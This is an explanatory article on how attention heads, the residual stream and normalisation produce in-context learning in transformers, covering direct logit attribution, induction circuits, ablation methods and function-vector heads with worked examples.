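# How attention heads and the residual stream jointly produce in-context learning

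## What happens inside a transformer when it learns from examples in the prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a new task, changes the weights, typically using thousands of labelled examples, whereas in-context learning changes only the prompt.

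Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They usually put between 10 and 100 worked examples into the prompt, about as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full prompt. They left open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training data, and the term does not imply either.

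Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass a vector for each token through a stack of similar layers. Some researchers explain in-context learning in transformers by identifying the attention heads responsible, the units that carry information from one token to another. Others explain it by describing the hidden states, which are the token vectors themselves. Heads take hidden states as input and change them at every layer, so how independent the two explanations can be depends on how heads and hidden states interact.

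### A sentiment prompt

A prompt with two labelled reviews and an unlabelled one is enough to follow those mechanics:

> The plot never gets going. Sentiment: negative  
> I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive  
> I like this movie. Sentiment:

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the same template for film reviews. Each labelled review is a demonstration, and the unlabelled one is the test input. The model succeeds if it gives "positive" a higher probability than any other token. The third line on its own is the zero-shot version of the task, which doesn't show whether the next token should be "positive", "good" or the start of a star rating. (Brown and colleagues' "zero-shot" prompts also include an instruction in words.)

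### From the last token to the answer

The prompt ends in a colon, and the model computes its prediction from the hidden state at that colon. The first hidden state is looked up in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 entries.

Older models add a second vector for the token's position. Most recent models instead bring position in later, inside the attention computation, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026). In these models, all three colons in the sentiment prompt start with the same vector as the colon in the zero-shot version. The layers must therefore produce whatever makes the model predict "positive" at the last colon.

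Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and both add their outputs to the hidden state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token in a form that holds equally for any token $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_i^{(l,j)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l,j)}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th head at that token, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP. The head outputs and the MLP output together make up the layer update. The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and every head and MLP output at that token, across all layers.

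Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

The heads of a layer work in parallel on $h^{(l-1)}$. The MLP comes after them and takes the hidden state with their outputs already in it. It multiplies that vector by a matrix that expands it, often to four times as many entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to the original width:

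$$m_i^{(l)} = W_2\,\sigma\!\left(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_j a_i^{(l,j)}\Big) + b_1\right) + b_2$$

"Norm" stands for normalisation, a rescaling that modern models apply to the input of every attention block and MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe the two usual forms in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. RMSNorm, the form in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

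Normalisation rescales only the copy of the stream that enters a component, so the stream keeps its size. The same head output therefore has less influence on later components when the rest of the hidden state is large. Many published equations leave normalisation out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) justify this in *Understanding AI from the Inside* by arguing that, for a fixed input, normalisation is equivalent to a linear map, which neighbouring weights can absorb, together with one scaling factor. That scaling factor changes from input to input.

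After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the hidden state once more and compares it with the unembedding vector $u_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The dot product is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_n^{(L)}\big), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

The index $n$ marks the last token. In the sentiment task, the sign of the dot product of the normalised hidden state with $u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}}$ determines which of the two labels scores higher. Because the hidden state is a sum, we can also project each component's output onto an unembedding vector separately, a technique called direct logit attribution.

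### What one attention head computes

Let $x_i$ be the normalised hidden state of token $i$ at the entrance to a layer. A head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These vectors are short. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, and each head works with 128 entries, about one per cent of the width of the stream. To compute its output at token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token $s$ up to and including $i$, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors with those weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the full width:

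$$\alpha_{i,s} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_{s'} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{s \le i} \alpha_{i,s}\, v_s$$

An attention head's query and key matrices determine how much weight it gives each token, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues treat each pair as a single matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$ for the first and $W_O W_V$ for the second. To show how separate the two functions are, they imagine running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the small models they studied, which had attention but no MLPs, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens if normalisation is ignored.

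The split between where a head attends and what it copies causes errors that Elhage and colleagues observed in one-layer models. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token, "in" or "at", affects how much attention the head gives to "keep", but not what the head copies from it.

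In the sentiment prompt, a head at the last colon might put most of its attention weight on the tokens "negative" and "positive". It would then transform the hidden states at those two tokens and add the result to the colon's hidden state. By the middle of the network, the hidden states at the two tokens hold more than the words themselves, since earlier heads may have added information about the reviews before them. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries or keys, and therefore where the later head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence of later heads on earlier ones composition.

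As originally described, the transformer joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns this calculation into the sum in the layer formula without changing the result. This lets researchers define a separate output for each head. Of the models that Todd and colleagues used, the smallest, GPT-J, has 448 heads, and the largest, Llama 2 70B, has 5,120.

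### Each token has its own residual stream

Each token has its own residual stream, and only attention moves information between streams. The attention formula sums over other tokens, whereas the formulas for the MLP, normalisation and unembedding use only one token's hidden state. Todd and colleagues therefore searched only the attention heads for the components that transmit a task.

The last colon has the same embedding as any other colon, so information about the word "like", the two possible labels and which label goes with which review can reach it only through attention heads, either directly or by way of other tokens. A transformer without attention would predict the same continuation after every colon, however large its MLPs.

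Information also moves only forward through the prompt. A head at token $i$ can read only tokens up to $i$, so the hidden states over the two demonstrations are the same whatever review comes third. The model can therefore compare the new review with the old ones only in the residual streams of the last line's tokens.

MLPs also contribute to in-context learning. An MLP at "positive" changes what a later head copies from that token, and an MLP at the last colon processes the information heads have moved there. Attention heads are the only route between tokens, but this doesn't show that they do most of the computation in in-context learning.

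### Models that change the sum

Most of this research used models with the additive update. Todd and colleagues studied GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2, and Yang and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. Some changes in newer models, such as the sharing of keys and values within groups of heads in Llama 3, don't affect the update. Two designs from 2026 change the update itself.

The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which give each token several parallel streams in place of one. If the rows of $X_l$ are a token's streams and $F_l$ is the layer's computation, the update takes the form

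$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $A_l$ merges the streams into a single input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the output over them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, a constraint that keeps repeated mixing from blowing up the signal. A head's output still enters by addition, but every later layer's $B$ matrix then redistributes it.

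Attention Residuals go further. In the formula that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, layer $l$ receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the embedding and $\delta_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Each layer has a learned query vector, and its weights are a softmax over the dot products of that vector with the normalised outputs. Two layers can weight the same earlier output quite differently, so the layers no longer share one running total. Kimi (2026) lists Attention Residuals as one of two architectural updates behind K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Results about heads and hidden states from Llama-type models need new tests before anyone applies them to K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

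### Explanation by heads and explanation by hidden states

Much of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from two interventions. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation recorded in another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that ablation can be treated as patching with zeros or averages instead of recorded values. On the sentiment prompt, a researcher could swap the two labels, run the model, save one head's output at the last colon, insert it into a run on the original prompt and measure how far the probability of "positive" falls. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts both interventions to models with parallel streams.

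One way to explain in-context learning is to identify the attention heads whose removal or replacement affects it and describe what they attend to. The best-known candidates are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Another approach starts from the hidden state at the last token, which is a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a method that condenses the task in the demonstrations into one such vector, called a task vector.

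Yang and colleagues object to treating model components and hidden states as separate entities, which they call "both unnecessary and misleading". They argue that heads transform hidden states layer by layer, and that these intermediate updates determine the output. An analysis that measures only how a head or a task vector affects the final prediction treats in-context learning as a black box, because it skips everything between the intervention and the answer.

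The layer formula makes the objection concrete. Ablating a head by setting its output to zero subtracts $a_i^{(l,j)}$ from a hidden state. Inserting a task vector adds a vector to a hidden state, and patching in a whole hidden state from another run adds the difference between the two states. Both experiments therefore change a hidden state in the residual stream, and later heads and MLPs respond to that change before the model computes any logits.

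The claim that attention heads and hidden states depend on each other needs different evidence from the claim that studying them separately is misleading. A head's matrices are the same for every prompt, while a hidden state belongs to one token of one prompt, and someone who accepts that each depends on the other may still find it practical to study them one at a time. To show that this practice misleads, one would need cases where studying only the heads, or only the hidden states, led to a wrong conclusion about how the model reached its answer.

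## Can a model's answer be divided exactly among its attention heads?

A model's logit for a token equals a sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP and the embedding, as long as the scale of the last normalisation stays fixed. That division is exact, but it doesn't show how much the answer depends on each head. A head can also change what later heads and MLPs add, and those changes appear in the later components' terms.

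### Direct logit attribution

The division starts from the formula for the last normalisation. If the vector $g$ holds RMSNorm's learned factors and $r$ is the root mean square, then

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \frac{g \odot h}{r(h)}, \qquad r(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

Here $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication and $d$ is the width of the stream. Because $g$ is the same for every prompt, it can move into the unembedding vector, giving $\tilde u_v = g \odot u_v$. The final hidden state is a sum of outputs, so the dot product splits into one term for each:

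$$z_v = \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot h_n^{(0)}}{r} + \sum_{l,j} \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot a_n^{(l,j)}}{r} + \sum_{l} \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot m_n^{(l)}}{r}$$

Each term on the right is the direct logit attribution of one component, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. The same division works with LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean is linear and can be applied to each term separately, and the learned bias only adds a constant to each token's logit.

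On the sentiment prompt, the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits is more useful, and replacing $\tilde u_v$ with $\tilde u_{\text{positive}} - \tilde u_{\text{negative}}$ gives its attribution. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a head that adds 2 to all of them has a large attribution for "positive" but no influence on the prediction. For the same reason, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, subtract the average logit before attributing anything.

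The sum includes only what heads add at the last token. It has no separate term for what they add at the demonstration tokens, although this may determine what a later head copies to the last token.

### The normalisation scale

The scale $r$ depends on the whole hidden state, so removing one component changes how much all the others contribute to the logits. For example, if component A adds (3, 0) to a two-entry hidden state and component B adds (0, 4), the total is (3, 4), which has length 5. Normalising it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). (RMSNorm sets the length to $\sqrt{d}$ instead, which makes no difference here.) If a token's unembedding vector is (1, 0), its logit is 0.6, and direct logit attribution attributes all of it to A.

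Removing B leaves (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). A's output hasn't changed, but it now contributes 1 to the logit instead of 0.6. B had an attribution of zero, yet it lowered the logit by 0.4.

Researchers commonly avoid the problem by freezing the scale at its value in the original run. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters. They compared each head's attribution with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output $c$ from the final hidden state $h$ and let the normalisation adjust:

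$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h) - u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h - c)$$

In GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the two figures differed on average by 49.07% of the mean size of the effect. The test covered all the model's heads on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, which were ordinary text rather than in-context learning prompts.

They then removed the cause. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model between removals. The discrepancy fell to 0.00%, whereas it was 57.85% in a control model that had the same fine-tuning with its LayerNorms in place. The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, and on text held out from the fine-tuning data it cost the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, about 0.03 in loss. (That model did go badly wrong on a handful of sequences from another dataset.)

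With a constant scale, direct logit attribution correctly measures what a head adds to the final hidden state. Baroni and colleagues also tried attribution patching, a fast, gradient-based estimate of activation patching. Removing LayerNorm didn't significantly improve it, contrary to what earlier literature had led researchers to expect. This suggests that most of its error comes from elsewhere in the network.

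### Direct and indirect effects

A head's direct effect on a logit passes from its output to the unembedding, with every later component's output held fixed. Its indirect effect passes through later heads and MLPs, which receive a different hidden state when the head is removed. The total effect of removing the head is the sum of the two. With a fixed scale, direct logit attribution equals the direct effect and leaves out the indirect one.

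The omission matters most when a later component cancels an earlier one. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. They projected the residual stream onto the output of one head in the first layer to measure how much of that output remained. Nearly all of it lasted through the second layer, but only 12% remained after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer added vectors in the opposite direction.

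To test whether these heads were responding to the first-layer head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to the later heads' value vectors and changed nothing else. This time 91% of the first-layer head's output remained after the third layer, so the later heads had been copying the vector and adding its negative.

In such a case, attribution assigns a large positive contribution to the early head and a large negative one to the later heads. Across 30 text samples, the later heads cancelled on average about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the difference between the model's top two tokens. If the early head's attribution is +1.00 and the later heads' is −0.61, both figures are correct terms of the sum. But removing the early head also removes the cancellation it causes in the later heads. Together, these two effects change the final difference by only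 0.39.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which the early head's attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom" and the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". They replaced the head's input with input from unrelated text 300 times, and its attribution hardly changed. The head added much the same vector whatever the prompt, so it could not have been using the cupboard sentence to choose the word. The same replacement strongly changed the attributions of four other heads with high scores. They recommend also using activation patching, which includes indirect effects, and testing prompts with different right answers. They studied one head in one small model, so it is unknown how common such cases are in larger models.

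### How one head changes another

One head can affect a later one in three ways, through its query, its key or its value vectors. Suppose that the normalised hidden state entering the later head at token $i$ is $e_i + p_i$, where $p_i$ is the earlier head's contribution and $e_i$ is everything else. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $s$ is

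$$(e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_s + p_s) = e_i^\top M e_s + p_i^\top M e_s + e_i^\top M p_s + p_i^\top M p_s, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The term $p_i^\top M e_s$ is query composition, where the earlier head's output changes the later head's query at the current token. The term $e_i^\top M p_s$ is key composition, where the earlier head's output changes how well token $s$ matches that query. The last term depends on the earlier head's output at both tokens. Value composition adds $W_O W_V p_s$ to what the later head copies from token $s$, and doesn't appear in the score.

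Elhage and colleagues treat two heads joined by value composition as one "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and the matrix that determines what it copies is the product of their corresponding matrices. If one head moves information from "Miles" to "Davis" and another moves it from "Davis" to a later word, the pair moves it from "Miles" to the later word. Query and key composition can't be treated this way, because they change the attention weights, and the softmax that produces those weights isn't linear.

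Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, so many pairs of heads barely interact. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues at first found only one substantial kind of composition, in which the output of a previous-token head in the first layer feeds into the keys of several heads in the second. They later discovered a bug in the software used to make their diagram of these interactions. The corrected diagram still contains this link, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

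### The induction circuit

Those second-layer heads are induction heads. Suppose that the text contains "Miles Davis" and, some sentences later, "Miles" again, and that each word is one token. Two heads are enough to make "Davis" the likely next token:

1. At the first "Davis", the previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds a vector that identifies "Miles" to the hidden state.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a key from that hidden state. Its key matrix picks out the part that the previous-token head added, so the key represents "the token before this one was Miles".
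3. At the second "Miles", the induction head computes a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Davis", and most of the attention weight goes there.
4. The value and output matrices copy the identity of "Davis" from that position into the hidden state at the second "Miles", which raises the logit of "Davis".

The previous-token head affects only where the induction head attends, since the copied content comes from the token "Davis" itself. Without the previous-token head, the key at "Davis" would contain nothing about the word before it, and the induction head could not find the right position. Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads in their model as "totally reliant" on the previous-token head.

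Experiments support this account. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token. One-layer models then learned this kind of copying, which they normally fail to do, because the altered keys supplied the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide. In a comment published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct check on two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss that came from removing the head. A similarly simple rule fit the induction head less well, recovering about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

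GPT-2 seems to have a second version that uses query composition. An earlier head at the second "Miles" attends to the first one and copies its position. The induction head turns that position into a query for the next position, where it finds "Davis". This version needs a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

On the sentiment prompt, an induction head that matches only one preceding token would attend from the last colon to both "negative" and "positive", because each follows a colon. It could raise both labels above other words, but it would need to match something about the reviews to raise the right label above the wrong one.

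### Sharing out the credit

Invented figures for the "Miles Davis" prompt show how much the measures can differ. Suppose the logit of "Davis" is 4.0 with both the previous-token head and the induction head in place, and 0.5 if either or both are removed. Suppose also that the normalisation scale is fixed and the previous-token head adds nothing relevant at the last token.

| | Direct logit attribution | Drop when this head alone is missing | Equal split |
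|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Induction head | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Direct logit attribution identifies which component added the vector that raised the logit. The induction head added it, so this method attributes the whole increase of 3.5 to that head. Removing a head measures how much the logit falls without it when everything else is still in place. Removing either head lowers the logit by 3.5, so the two drops add up to 7, twice the actual increase.

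The equal split, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is a rule for sharing the joint result fairly. It averages what a head adds over the two possible orders in which the heads can be restored. The previous-token head adds nothing if it is restored first and 3.5 if it is restored second, and the same holds for the induction head. Each head's share is therefore 1.75, which is an average and not an effect that occurs in any single run of the model.

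All three columns are consistent with the pair contributing 3.5 in total, and differ only in how they divide that amount. No further measurement of this model would show which division is correct, because the logit is already known for every combination of the two heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this kind of dependence an AND gate. They contrast it with an OR gate, where either component is enough, and an ADDER gate, where the contributions add. In an OR gate with the same totals, removing either head alone would change nothing, so the two drops would sum to zero. Single removals divide the total correctly only in an ADDER gate.

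The result also depends on whether the test removes heads or restores them. In the invented case, starting without either head and restoring one leaves the logit at 0.5, so both heads seem useless, although removing either one seemed to eliminate the whole effect. With an OR gate, the results are reversed. Chen and colleagues therefore combine both tests to distinguish AND gates from OR gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions that were both necessary, as in the induction circuit.

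### Drops that exceed the whole

Single-head drops can also add up to too much in trained models. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In these models, some first-layer heads carry information from the token before the gap and others from the token after it. Induction heads in the next layer use this information to find the same two tokens elsewhere in the text and copy the token between them.

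Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256, with some tokens masked. The induction score is how much higher the log-probability of the right token is, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), than in a sequence without the repetition. Catruna and Radoi removed one head at a time by replacing its output with its average on unrepeated sequences. The forward score in the table measures copying from the first half to the second, and the last column is the sum of the two drops.

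| Layers and run | Forward score | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head | Sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 4.21 |
| 2, B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 | 3.69 |
| 2, C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 4.35 |
| 3, A | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 6.32 |
| 3, B | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 5.87 |
| 3, C | 4.51 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 5.16 |

The sum is larger than the forward score in all six models. Catruna and Radoi attribute this to both removals disrupting the same later copying step. The two heads don't form a pure AND gate, since a model that loses one of them keeps part of its score. On prompts where the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another, removing either head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

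These models had no MLPs, and Catruna and Radoi had replaced LayerNorm's variable scale with a constant, so neither can explain the excess. Part of it may come from the final softmax, because the score is a log-probability, not a logit. Composition also contributes, because every masked position starts with the same embedding and the induction head therefore needs a first-layer head to build its query as well as its key. In the largest term of its attention score, the same first-layer pathway supplied both, as in $p_i^\top M p_s$ in the expansion above. Halving the first-layer head's output would cut such a term to a quarter.

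### Freezing the attention patterns

The effects of removing individual heads come closer to adding up if the attention weights can't change. Olsson and colleagues remove heads in two ways. In a full ablation, they set a head's output to zero and let everything after it recompute. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they also remove the head but freeze all attention weights at their values from an intact run. Later heads then attend to the same tokens as before, though the content they copy still changes.

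In a two-layer model without MLPs, and with a fixed normalisation scale, frozen attention turns the logit into a sum over paths:

$$z = z_{\text{direct}} + \sum_{h} z_h + \sum_{h_1, h_2} z_{h_1 h_2}$$

The direct path runs from the embedding to the logits, each $z_h$ passes through one head, and each $z_{h_1 h_2}$ passes through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head by value composition. Removing a head subtracts every term that contains it. If each head is removed separately, the resulting drops in the logits therefore add up to the heads' total contribution, except that each two-head term is counted twice. Elhage and colleagues found that these terms made little difference to the loss of their two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues call the relationship "almost linear" and consider such ablations a principled measure of each head's contribution in attention-only models.

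But freezing the patterns also removes query and key composition from the measurement. In the invented case, a pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head leaves the induction head attending to "Davis", and the logit stays at 4.0. The credits are 0 and 3.5, the same as in direct logit attribution. They add up because the method holds fixed the induction head's attention pattern, which is how the previous-token head affects the answer. Olsson and colleagues use pattern-preserving ablations in their main results and give the full ablations in an appendix.

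In models with MLPs, the effects of removing individual heads needn't add up to the effect of removing them together, even when attention is frozen. If a neuron outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and two heads supply $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, its output is 1 with both heads and 0 without either. Removing each head alone lowers the output by 1, so the drops sum to 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. Olsson and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, an MLP mechanism that relies on two heads but works reasonably well with one. They add that removing a head may shift an MLP's typical input and break its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. They therefore consider their ablations strong evidence about which heads matter in small attention-only models, but only suggestive for models with MLPs.

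Normalisation can also hide a head's importance. If two heads each add (3, 0) and the rest of the model adds (0, 4), the normalised first entry is about 0.83, and attribution gives each head 0.42. Removing one head lowers the entry by only 0.23, to 0.60, because normalisation then scales up the remaining head's contribution.

### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that this sort of linearity offers researchers little. He stacks the outputs of all attention blocks and MLPs up to layer $\ell$ as columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$. Leaving out the embedding, the hidden state is $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This is a linear combination, but the outputs it combines depend on one another.

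The difficulty appears when someone adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state at an earlier layer $q$. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, the later hidden state would become $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least change by some simple function of $v$. What it actually becomes is

$$h'^{(\ell)} = \mathcal{H}'\mathbf{1} + v$$

where every column of $\mathcal{H}'$ after layer $q$ may differ from the original. Hewitt attributes the changes mainly to the non-linear functions in MLPs and normalisation, and also to attention, which may now bring in different information from other tokens.

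Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, because its hidden state is also a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. By that standard, every layered network is deeply linear. He concludes that the architecture alone gives no reason to expect success from methods such as the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to hidden states from middle layers, or steering a model by adding vectors. These methods must be judged by their results. He accepts that they often work to some extent, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to added vectors.

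Defenders of the additive view can fairly reply to the comparison with other networks that a sum with zero weight on every earlier layer has only one term, so it divides nothing. A transformer's sum has a term for every head, so attribution can separate an induction head's contribution from that of an MLP twenty layers later. Hewitt grants that the logits are linear in the last layer's output, and direct logit attribution needs only that linearity and a fixed scale in the last normalisation.

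They can also answer part of the objection about normalisation. Elhage and colleagues treat the scale as a factor that reweights all the paths through a given layer without changing which paths exist, though they admit that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. Baroni and colleagues' results support a stronger answer, because GPT-2 works almost as well when the scale is a constant.

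There is no comparable answer for MLPs. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they can't extend their linear treatment through an MLP's activation function. Attention is also a bigger obstacle than Hewitt's emphasis on MLPs and normalisation suggests. The induction circuit needs neither of them, yet there is no unique way to divide the credit for its answer between its heads, because one head determines where the other attends. Freezing the attention weights restores linearity, but those weights already reflect the previous-token head's effect on where the induction head attends.

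## Which attention heads does in-context learning depend on?

When a prompt contains demonstrations, a model's accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose average output helps the model perform the task. Induction heads matter more for repeating text from earlier in the context. Researchers concluded this after removing groups of heads and measuring what the model could no longer do. These tests work without a unique way to divide credit among individual heads, but they don't show how the heads in a group work together.

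### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Their main measure didn't use demonstrations. They ran models on ordinary text and compared the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right token, at the 50th and the 500th token:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

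A larger difference means that the model gains more from the 450 extra tokens of context. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later named this measure in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* to distinguish it from accuracy on tasks with demonstrations.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They classified a head as an induction head if it showed the induction attention pattern on these sequences and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

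"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) covers 34 models, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from the additional context.

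The change also showed in predictions of single words. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues noted that models might learn to compose heads across layers in general during this window, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They also had only about 15 training snapshots for the larger models. They got stronger evidence by altering the architecture to mix keys. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

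The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied partly on examples. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another responded to lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the same category.

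This is close to classification from demonstrations, but a few well-chosen heads can't show how much of a model's accuracy depends on induction. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Induction heads account for | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
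| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is also unlikely to track how well models learn tasks from demonstrations, because it barely differs between small and large models. After the abrupt change, it was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which this measure leaves out.

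### The induction score and the function-vector score

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues had identified in 2023. They needed a score for each kind.

For the induction score, they generated 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ and repeated them as $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. They then added up the attention that a head $a$ gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

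$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_{r'_i,\; r_{i+1}}$$

Dividing by the head's total attention puts the score between 0 and 1. The score is averaged over 1,000 sequences of random tokens, so the head can't rely on familiar word pairs. It measures only where a head attends, not whether the head copies what it attends to.

The function-vector score measures a head's effect on the answer. It takes three steps:

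1. Run the model on many prompts for one task $t$, each with ten correct demonstrations, and average the head's output to get $\bar a^{\,t}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows the task. A prompt about capitals might now contain "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with the head's output replaced by $\bar a^{\,t}$, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises.

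$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

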